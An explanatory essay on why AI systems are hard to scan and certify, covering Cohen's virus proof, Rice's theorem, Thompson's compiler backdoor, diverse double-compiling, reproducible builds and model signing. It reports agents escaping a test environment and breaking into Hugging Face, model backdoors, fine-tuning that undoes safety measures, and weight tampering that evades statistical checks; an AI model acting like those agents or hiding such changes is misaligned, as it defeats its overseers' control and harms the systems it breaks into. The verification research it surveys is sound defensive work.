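# Why AI systems that cannot be fully scanned for hidden faults are hard to trust, and how they can be verified

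## What can be inspected in an AI system, and what keeps changing

When an organisation buys software, someone usually scans it for malicious code and tests it before anyone relies on it. Buyers and regulators now ask whether AI systems can also be checked for viruses and confirmed to be stable. Ordinary tools work well on some parts of an AI system but badly on the part that determines most of its behaviour. Their findings also apply only to the version examined, which may not be the version running next month.

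Here, an AI system means a trained model and the software around it. The model is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Its constants, called *weights*, are set by an automatic training process, not chosen by a programmer. The surrounding software, called the *harness*, assembles the model's input text, connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a database, and passes on its output. A *scan* automatically inspects code, files or weights and gives a verdict such as "clean" or "suspicious". How useful a scan is depends on which part of the system it covers.

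| Part | What it holds | What a person or tool can read in it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that result from training, often billions of them | Every number, but hardly ever what a given number does |
| Model file | The weights as they sit on disk, with a description of the network | The format, and any program code inside the file, which malware scanners can look for |
| Harness | Prompts, tool connections, control flow, scoring code | Nearly everything, as with other software, if the source code is at hand |
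| Training data | The text, images or records from which the model learned | Any single item; nobody reads the whole |
| Memory | Notes, past conversations and documents that the system stores and consults later | The entries, mostly plain text, as they stand on the day of the reading |

### Who gets to look

The table assumes that an inspector has access to all five parts, but few do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes auditors by what they can access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate values the network computes (its activations), and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is between the two. "Outside-the-box" access means documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. According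 to the paper, nobody can test all the possible inputs, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test sets do not contain. These include backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model and that stay dormant until a particular input or condition, the trigger, appears.

Customers who rent a model over the internet mostly have black-box access. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines one such customer, which controls its own case data and can log the model's inputs and outputs if the contract allows. The customer cannot see the weights, the activations or the data used to train the base model.

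Outside investigators may also have limited access, even after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

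More access would help, but how much depends on the audit task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. More queries and a larger probe helped more than access did in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. For detecting lies told by four large language models, access to a first hidden layer (one stage of the network's intermediate results) was crucial, but access to further layers was not. On kinds of lie absent from the probe's training data, access to more layers did not always help.

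The researchers trained all of these probes on labelled examples, for which they already knew the right answer. No such examples exist for a fault that nobody has seen before.

### Why weights do not read like source code

Suppose a vault needs an alarm that rings when someone turns exactly one of its two keys. A programmer can write this in one line:

```
alarm = (key_a != key_b)
```

Anyone who knows that `!=` means "differs from" can see what the line does. A neural network can do the same job with nine numbers:

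```
1, 1, 0,   1, 1, -1,   1, -2, 0
```

Let *a* and *b* each be 1 if the corresponding key is turned and 0 otherwise. The first three numbers produce an intermediate value $h_1 = \max(0, a + b + 0)$, the next three produce $h_2 = \max(0, a + b - 1)$, and the last three produce the output $h_1 - 2h_2 + 0$. With neither key turned, the output is 0. With one key turned, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so the output is 1 and the alarm rings. With both turned, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The network is correct, but no number in the list stands for a key, an alarm or "exactly one".

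Changing the −2 to −1 makes the output 2 − 1 = 1 when both keys are turned, so the alarm rings for one key *or* both, which is a different rule. Yet −1 looks no more suspicious than −2. Doubling the first three numbers and halving the seventh also changes the list, but the alarm behaves exactly as before. A virus scanner can detect a lot of malicious code by checking for known fragments, but a catalogue of known bad numbers would help find few faults.

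Anyone can fully test a model with nine numbers and four possible inputs by trying each input. A large language model has billions of weights and accepts any text up to some length limit, so nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers with white-box access can study the model's activations, use its weights to search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and fine-tune it to bring out dormant capabilities. These methods do find problems, but they don't produce a listing that a reviewer could check line by line and approve.

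### Static analysis, testing and the two kinds of error

There are two broad ways to check ordinary software. *Static analysis* means examining the code without running it. *Testing*, in the narrow sense, means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with what they should be. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) sets out what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regards as the minimum of both. Static scanners range from simple searches for obsolete functions to tools that can verify that code faithfully implements a communication protocol. Testing raises few false alarms, if any, because a wrong output can be observed directly.

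The same guidelines call for enough test cases to run at least 80% of the code, a measure that programmers call coverage. They also list neural-network code among the kinds of software that need specialised testing, which they leave out. Coverage is a poor measure for a plain neural network because the same multiplications run whatever the input. A single test of the vault alarm with neither key turned "covers" all nine numbers, but does not show what happens when somebody turns both keys.

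We shouldn't expect complete verification even of ordinary code. NASA's software handbook calls it "all but impossible" to verify that a program fully follows safety or security coding standards, but it still requires teams to make their best effort.

A check can raise an alarm about something harmless, which is a *false positive*, or pass something bad, which is a *false negative*. A check is *sound* if it never gives a false negative and *complete* if it never gives a false positive. It is easy to make a check sound by rejecting everything, or complete by approving everything. Achieving both is hard, and Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that it is impossible for viruses in general.

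The frequency of backdoors and the scanner's error rates matter as much as the definitions. In an invented example, a scanner checks 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models, or about a hundred. More than nine in ten of its alarms are therefore false, and one model with a backdoor is among the roughly 9,900 it passes as clean.

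*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a real figure for false negatives. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. The reviewer's miss rate across all bugs may be lower, because these bugs had already slipped past capable engineers and were presumably harder to spot than most. The catch rate is also difficult to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give a count of false alarms with it.

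### Two meanings of "stable"

The buyer's other question, whether the system is stable, is really two questions that people tend to run together.

*Input stability* means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Engineers usually call this robustness, and they can test for it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier. Testers add a specified kind of noise to the test images and measure whether the classifier keeps the accuracy its makers promised. The result applies only to that kind of noise, so other disturbances need separate tests.

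*Stability over time* means that behaviour stays acceptable as the system changes. It is different from stability under small changes to the input. A classifier can pass every noise test in March and be replaced in April by one that fails them. Another may go unchanged for years and still misread a stop sign whenever a few pixels change. If a certificate describes a system only as "stable", the buyer cannot tell which property the certifier checked.

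### What changes after the check

An AI system can change in at least five ways after an inspector has finished with it.

The supplier may *retrain* the model, typically on newer data, which can change nearly every weight at once. The supplier or customer may also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further, but more briefly, on a narrower set of examples. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models.

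Memory accumulates even when no one decides to change the system. The weights and the harness stay the same, but a system that consults last week's notes is working from different input from when the inspector tested it. A supplier's update can also change the system. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* describes a customer who uses a hosted model that the vendor may replace with another version, and who has no control over the update process.

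Finally, in *self-modification*, an AI system edits its own harness or weights and then runs the edited version. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* distinguishes this from the more common and less troublesome case of an agent that checks its intermediate results and revises its plan during a task, which leaves the system itself unchanged. In the post's hypothetical example, a logistics company's routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. The post argues that each rewrite destroys part of the trail from an output back to a decision and a responsible person, unless the company keeps logs that nobody can alter. This is a legal argument about the duties of company directors and doesn't count the firms that run such agents, but working examples of self-rewriting coding agents exist.

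The vault alarm shows why a verdict on one version does not carry over to the next. The change from −2 to −1 alters the output for only one of the four possible inputs. An inspector who retests only the other three will pass the new version, although the old certificate correctly describes only the previous network. A reviewer of ordinary source code can display and read the lines that differ between two versions. An owner with both sets of weights can compare them too, but after retraining the comparison may show a small change in almost every number, without showing which changes matter. A customer using a hosted service cannot make this comparison because they do not have the two files.

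The options are to inspect every new version from scratch or to find a guarantee that still holds after the system changes. Inspecting every version is reasonable if they arrive once a year, but it gets harder as they arrive more often.

### How much code AI now writes

They are arriving faster, partly because AI systems now write much of the code. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This self-reported figure counts lines that went into production and that the company could attribute to Claude. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports a later figure from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of more than 90% of code contributions in September. The two figures do not establish a ten-point rise over the summer, because the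 prospectus does not define a "contribution". It also warns that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic's leaders had already been quoting 90% or more by a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

The trend extends well beyond one company. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that agents started over 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on GitHub, the largest host of source code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures are also the company's own count.

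Human checking has not kept up. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar problem in work records from more than 700 software companies. After the companies adopted coding agents, the average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. At Anthropic, Claude also helps to produce training data and run evaluations and safety audits for later models, so the system under inspection increasingly helps to build and inspect its successors.

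The nine cases below, from Cohen's proof about virus detectors to hosted models that change after approval, show where inspection was not enough and what assumptions the alternatives depend on.

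## Cohen's proof that no program detects every virus

More access helps an inspector, but even one who can read everything faces a limit. Fred Cohen found this limit in the early 1980s, when he was a doctoral student at the University of Southern California studying programs that spread by copying themselves. He proved that any detector will get some programs wrong, even if it has their complete code and can take any finite time to decide.

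In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. The definition doesn't require harm. One of his examples asks the user's permission, compresses a program file to save disk space, and attaches itself so that it can unpack the file later. A detector in Cohen's sense therefore only has to determine whether a program copies itself into others, not whether it is malicious, which people might disagree about.

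### A program that asks the detector about itself

Suppose someone sells a perfect detector, D. It reads any program and always returns either "virus" or "clean". Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, described a program that D cannot judge correctly. In simplified form:

```
program contrary:
    if D(contrary) = "clean":
        infect another program
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If D returns "clean", `contrary` infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "virus", `contrary` stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong again. D has no other answer to give, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Any real detector must misjudge at least one program or run forever on it. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no single program can answer it correctly for every input.

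The program has to contain a copy of D, which an attacker can get by buying the scanner. It also has to pass its own code to D, which it can do by copying the part of memory that holds its instructions.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, by the computer scientist David Evans, gives a different proof that doesn't need a program like `contrary`, which consults the detector in order to defy it. The proof starts from Alan Turing's result of the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually finishes or runs forever. Waiting doesn't settle the matter, because a program still running after a million steps might finish on the next one. Evans takes any program P and builds a new one that runs P and then infects a file. To stop P from infecting anything itself, the new program redirects P's file changes to temporary copies and deletes them afterwards. The new program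 is a virus exactly when P finishes, so a perfect virus detector could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

A scanner can still detect a particular virus. Cohen's sample virus puts the line 1234567 at the top of every file it infects, so a scanner can refuse to run files that start with that line. An attacker who knows this can evade the scanner by changing the line to 123456. Cohen also described a virus that inserts random harmless statements each time it copies itself, and he proved that no program can always tell whether two versions of a program do the same thing. An inspector who has approved one version of a program therefore can't rely on a general-purpose tool to confirm that an update behaves identically.

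Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time. Viruses can't spread between users who never share programs, but few people would accept a computer on which they could not use anyone else's work.

### Rice's theorem

Evans's construction works for many behaviours besides infection. If the last step is "delete the customer database" or "print the letter X", the rest of the argument stays the same. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

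"Behavioural" here refers to what a program computes, not how it is written. A tool can easily count a program's lines or check whether a forbidden command appears in its text, but it cannot always tell whether the program will ever run that command. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't, which is true of nearly every property a buyer would care about.

Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that always gives a correct answer for any program whatever. It allows a proof about one program, a procedure that works for a limited family of programs, or a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". It also assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory. The argument over AI is mostly about whether these exceptions cover the systems that people want to check.

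### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the theorem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They imagined a program that runs some computation and, if the computation finishes, harms people. Anyone who could always predict whether such a program would cause harm could solve Turing's halting problem. To extend this result to AI, they assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They also dismissed *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range. In their view, it works only for restricted kinds of programs, and a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in that way.

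The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, replied the following month. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion, because the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers regularly work out what specific software will do, and they have formally verified an operating system. They can also write code so that it is easier to verify.

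CSER also challenged the assumption about running any program. A person could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but the calculations people actually do depend on their purposes. Designers could also build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

CSER is right about the logic of Rice's theorem, but whether a particular program can be verified also depends on the property being checked. A Python interpreter is one particular program, yet nobody can predict what it will do on every possible script, because that would mean predicting every script. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) similarly claim that the behaviour of any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will be undecidable. Still, an engineer might be able to prove that the interpreter never writes outside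 a certain folder, whatever the script.

Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption is also more realistic now than it was in 2021. Coding agents routinely write and run programs, so their harnesses execute code that no engineer chose in advance. Engineers can still limit how long that code runs and what it can access.

CSER conceded that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee in practice, which it considered a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero. An engineer who followed either side would expect some errors and try to reduce them.

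### Building from parts that already have proofs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, used the theorem to argue for a different way of building AI. They assumed that a *judge* already existed, a program that reads a model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They called a model aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Using an argument like Cohen's, they concluded that no verifier can read the code of any given model and always decide correctly whether the model is aligned. A model could make the verifier wrong by running it on the model's own code, then producing an unacceptable output if the verifier approved the model and an acceptable one otherwise.

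Therefore, no verifier can handle every model. Melo and colleagues concluded that developers should build models from a few components that have proofs, combined only through operations that preserve the proven property, and stop trying to certify whatever training produces. In their example, the property is that a computation finishes. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then finishes, so any finite stack of layers also finishes.

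Running time is an unusually convenient property, though. For any other property, someone has to prove that combining the parts preserves it, and it looks doubtful that harmlessness is preserved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that individually aligned AI systems can still form a harmful collective.

Melo and colleagues also proposed a filter, in which the judge checks each output as the model produces it and the system returns a harmless stock answer if the judge rejects it. Nobody has to predict the model's behaviour, provided that the model always finishes and gives the judge something to check. Evans similarly argues that anti-malware software that watches a program run and blocks forbidden actions could in theory be perfect, if someone could define those actions precisely enough. Cohen had been less hopeful, because a virus uses the same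 system services as legitimate programs. Even a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself.

The filter therefore shifts the difficulty to the judge. If a coding assistant outputs a program, a judge that must decide whether that program will ever infect another has to solve Cohen's original problem. It can avoid missing a virus by rejecting anything it can't analyse, but then it will also reject useful code.

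The proposal also includes a guarantee that the system stops. A language model's harness normally cuts off its answer after a fixed number of steps. But if the harness runs the model in a loop, as in an agent, nothing guarantees that the loop will end. In the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter, or a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. The system would always end in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which specialists could examine individually.

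Melo and colleagues claim that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable, which is too strong. Consider a program that accepts a whole number *n*, runs another program P for *n* steps, and misbehaves if P has finished by then. It halts on every input, but whether it ever misbehaves depends on whether P ever finishes, which is Turing's halting problem. An exhaustive check requires a limit on the inputs as well as on the running time, and the neural network in their example has both. They also acknowledge that a system guaranteed to halt may still turn out to be misaligned when checked.

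### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument from fixed systems to self-modifying ones. It models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Its central theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status after the update. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent safety certificate.

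He also argues that putting a second AI in charge of the first doesn't help, because the second needs checking too. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, had described the same regress for mathematical proofs, which can be trusted only as much as whoever or whatever checked them.

These conclusions depend heavily on the preprint's definitions. It defines an AGI as a system that can compute anything a computer can and can modify itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem doesn't apply if a designer permits only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. A company might well accept that limit, and its system could still be useful for a wide range of work.

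The theorem also requires the update to depend only on what a program computes, not on its code, but real updates don't meet this requirement. An agent that edits its harness works on the text of the code, so it may edit two programs differently even though they behave identically. Doubling three of the vault alarm's numbers and halving another left its behaviour unchanged, but retraining could still change the two versions differently.

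The proof also assumes that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. This is strange, since a program that does nothing is often the safest one, but it doesn't matter much because the proof needs only one program whose status stays the same after the update and one whose status changes.

The preprint's main conclusion has a more serious gap. Gumbau Mezquita claims that, even if the current version of a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be. His own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update makes it run forever on every input except 0, so no program is safe after the update. An algorithm that always answers "no" is therefore right about every program now known to be safe. The undecidable question in the example is whether the current version is safe.

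The weaker claim that prediction is impossible for some update rules does hold. Suppose that a program is safe if it correctly answers one particular question, and that the update makes it finish the computation it would have done on some other input before answering. The next version is safe only if that computation finishes, and we can't learn whether it will from the current version's correct answer. For other update rules prediction is trivial, and designers have some choice over which rule they use. They can also install a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, although a theorem discussed with the Gödel machine below limits gates too.

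Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is simpler. For any schedule of finite tests, he constructs a series of versions that pass each test but misbehave on inputs outside that test. He accepts that only evidence about a particular system can show whether it behaves that way.

### A fixed network on a finite machine

A trained network on real hardware has limited memory and accepts inputs of limited size. If its inputs are *L* bits long, an inspector can in principle run all $2^L$ of them and check every output, so the question is decidable. The vault alarm has only four possible inputs, but for a model that reads 1,000 characters of eight bits each, *L* is 8,000, and the number of possible inputs has about 2,400 digits, which is too many for anyone to check this way.

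The same is true of ordinary computers. A finite machine without outside input has a limited number of states, and if it returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. As Evans explains, simulating a program for long enough would therefore show whether it finishes. But even 16 kilobytes of memory, about the least in any computer on sale when he wrote, can hold $2^{131072}$ different contents, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

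For a fixed network, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Methods that avoid trying every input can greatly reduce it, as the example of a small collision-avoidance network below will show, but they aren't guaranteed to work well on every network. Großmann cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. He adds that this is a worst-case result and doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify.

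### The errors a scanner has to choose between

A scanner that screens incoming software can't wait for an exhaustive search. If it must give a verdict on every program, then by Cohen's theorem it will get some wrong, but its makers can influence which ones. They can make it sound, so that it misses no viruses but has to reject some harmless programs, or complete, so that it raises no false alarms but has to let some viruses through.

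Most scanners both raise false alarms and miss some viruses. Cohen was willing to accept both kinds of error in return for catching many real viruses. Evans describes commercial vendors making a similar compromise, because too many false alarms annoy customers and missed viruses harm them. Letting a scanner return "unknown" would make its reports more accurate, but someone would still have to decide whether to run the program.

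The two errors can do very different amounts of harm, even for the same program. If the scanner returns "virus" for `contrary`, the user loses a program that would have done nothing, whereas `contrary` spreads if the scanner returns "clean".

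## Thompson's compiler and the checking of where software came from

Cohen assumes in his proof that the inspector has the program that will run. Reviewers usually read the source code instead, which a *compiler* translates into an *executable*, the file of machine instructions that the computer carries out. They assume that the executable does what the source code describes. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture how a tampered compiler can produce an executable that does something else, without leaving a trace in any source code.

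### A backdoor that survives clean source code

A compiler is also a program that needs compiling. The Unix C compiler was written in C, so an older version had to compile each new one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless consequence. Suppose C's designers want to let programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The existing compiler rejects `\v`, so someone writes the number 11 in the new compiler's source code, compiles it and installs the result. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the installed compiler will replace it with 11. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

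A backdoor can pass from compiler to compiler in the same way. In outline, Thompson's altered compiler worked like this:

```
to compile a program:
    if it is the login program:
        add a secret password that always works
    if it is the compiler:
        add both of these "if" rules
    translate the program
```

The first rule let Thompson log in as any user, but anyone who read the compiler's source would notice it. The second rule let him remove both rules from the source. Once he had compiled the altered source and installed the executable as the official compiler, he could restore the original source. Whenever someone compiled that clean source, the installed compiler recognised it and put both rules into the new executable.

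Reading the source code of the login program or the compiler doesn't reveal the tampering, and recompiling them doesn't remove it if the only available compiler is the tampered one. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), by the security researcher David Wheeler, reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, a tool that turns machine instructions into readable text, so that it hid the extra code.

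The idea was about ten years old by then. Thompson credited it to an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an earlier operating system, but couldn't remember which report. Wheeler traces it to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who described a self-perpetuating compiler backdoor in 1974.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Following this advice literally would rule out almost all computing, especially since he added that a processor's microcode could carry the same attack. A more usable lesson is that we can learn what a program does by reviewing its source code only if we have separate evidence that the executable came from that source. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, try a similar attack on AI coding agents that rewrite themselves.

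### Compiling twice with a second compiler

In a short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to get that evidence. Wheeler named the method diverse double-compiling in a 2005 conference paper. In his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), he proved that it works under stated assumptions and tested it on real compilers.

Call the suspect compiler's executable A and its published source code S. In the simplest case, the maker claims to have produced A by compiling S with an earlier copy of the same compiler. The tester also needs T, an independent compiler for the same language, and does the following:

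1. Compile S with T. The result, X, is a new compiler that should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will almost certainly be different files, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But if A hasn't been tampered with, both are translations of S, so they should produce the same output from the same input. When the input is S, that output should be A, so Y should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's two rules, Y won't match, because A never ran during the test and so couldn't insert them into Y.

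Wheeler's test avoids Cohen's limit on telling whether two programs behave identically because it checks whether the two files have the same bits, which any computer can do.

The test depends on several assumptions:

- T, the comparison tool and the computer have no hidden behaviour that would affect the result. T can contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect this particular compilation.
- T gives every language feature used in S the meaning that S relies on.
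- Compilation is *deterministic*, which means that the same source code, settings and other inputs always give the same bits.
- The tester has genuine copies of A and S, and knows which settings the maker used.

The first assumption is the hardest to justify, but the tester can make it more plausible by choosing a compiler from another company, or one written before A existed. An attacker would then have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways.

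Wheeler tried the method on a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The files didn't match, and the differences included instructions for recognising a login program, which a compiler has no good reason to contain. The files also didn't match at first for the Tiny C Compiler, which appeared to be uncorrupted. After much effort, Wheeler traced the mismatch to an ordinary bug in the handling of 8-bit numbers and to two bytes that the compiler never set. The files matched once he worked around both problems.

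He then tested the C compiler in GCC, which most Linux systems use, with a compiler from Intel as T. His team had wanted to check the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it made that copy, so Wheeler built his own from the public source. He eventually got an exact match, after finding that GCC's build process didn't recompile one library although its documentation said it would. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may well have an innocent cause.

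A match shows only that A corresponds to S. If S contains a backdoor, A will contain it too, but reviewers can look for it in readable code. They also need to check every release. Otherwise, an attacker could add a self-copying backdoor to the source of one version and delete it from the source of the next, and the next version's executable would still inherit it.

### Builds that anyone can repeat

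Most software companies don't ask outsiders to verify their compilers, but the idea of rebuilding a program and comparing the bits has spread. A *build* is the process of turning source code into the files that users install. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, instructions and build environment can recreate those files bit for bit. Testers usually compare *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. In practice, changing even one bit of a file changes its hash.

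The main benefit is that several parties can do the check independently. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), explains that they can agree on the correct result and treat any different one as suspect. If an attacker broke into one company's build server and altered its output, the resulting file would differ from the one everyone else builds from the public source.

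Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a file that includes the time it was created. Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, has spent years removing these differences. On standard PC processors, Reproducible Builds has reproduced 36,285 of the 37,679 source packages (96.3%) in Debian's next release. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software would block new packages that testers can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that there would be some exceptions.

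Python packaging is further behind. Cannon (2026) writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that it still has no defined way to do reproducible builds. This affects AI systems directly, because many harnesses rely on Python packages.

Reproducible builds might not have caught Thompson's backdoor. The specified build environment includes the compiler, so if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, they will all reproduce the same backdoor and their hashes will agree. Wheeler's method addresses this problem by using a second compiler.

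### Training as the build step

Training is like the build step for a model. The inputs are the training code, the data, the settings and the random numbers that determine the starting weights, and the output is the finished weights. An outsider could in principle repeat the training and compare hashes of the weights, but developers rarely publish all the inputs, and a second run costs about as much as the first.

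Even the developer may not get the same weights twice, because of rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 up to 1010.

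Real chips keep more digits, but training a large model spreads an enormous number of additions over many chips, and their order can depend on which chip finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a tiny discrepancy can grow. Engineers can fix the order and the random numbers, which usually slows training, but to get identical results they also need the same software and equivalent hardware. Wheeler's method has no direct counterpart here because S determines exactly which bits a correct compiler should output, whereas an independent implementation of the same training method can round differently and still be correct.

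Even quantisation, a much smaller build step, is already hard to check. It stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and people who run models on their own computers often download *quantised* versions. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face, all in a popular format called GGUF. None recorded enough about the build environment for an outsider to repeat the quantisation from the record alone, and the format has no field for this information.

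Some of the files could be reproduced with more information, though. Liu and Tsai chose four collections that disclosed their other inputs and tried to recreate eight files. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in the main 4-bit format. After they worked out two missing details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on standard PC processors, and five matched on Arm processors, the kind used in most phones. One was whether the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Fixing that setting gave identical files on every platform they tested and made the model's text predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure.

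Quantisation could probably become reproducible if publishers kept better records. Full training is much harder to reproduce, so a checker may have to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights looked the same as harmless differences between build environments. Their statistical test completely missed a targeted change to the *embedding*, the table that converts pieces of text into numbers.

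### Signed files and lists of components

Researchers and companies have therefore developed ways to check a model's origin without repeating its training. Engineers use *provenance* to mean a record of what went into a system, who made it and how.

The simplest method is a digital signature. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signing software computes a hash of the model and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and use the matching public key to confirm that the file hasn't changed since the key's owner signed it. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, gives publishers short-lived keys tied to their existing online identities and records each signature in a public log.

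Signing takes little work beyond reading the whole file once, but the publisher has to sign again after every fine-tuning. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, although customers have to arrange the check themselves when they download one. Red Hat ships a tool that can check the signature automatically before a server loads a model, if an administrator has marked that server for checking.

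A signature covers only the signed file. Liu and Tsai point out that the developer typically signs the original weights, while many users run a version that a third party quantised. The third party can sign its version too, but this proves only who published it, and a dishonest publisher can validly sign a file with a backdoor.

A *component inventory*, also called a bill of materials, lists what a product contains. If researchers find a flaw in a software library, its users can search their inventories to see which systems are affected. SPDX and CycloneDX are established formats for ordinary software, and CycloneDX has an extension for machine learning. Tools can generate much of the list, but someone has to keep it accurate as the system changes. Unless somebody checks the inventory, users are relying on the supplier's claims about what the product contains.

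*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that these inventories can name the AI model used in a product but don't record which model and tools made a particular change or whether a person reviewed it. A separate framework, SLSA, covers the build. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its records include who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and hashes of the components. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that neither inventories nor SLSA records show how the finished product reached the customer.

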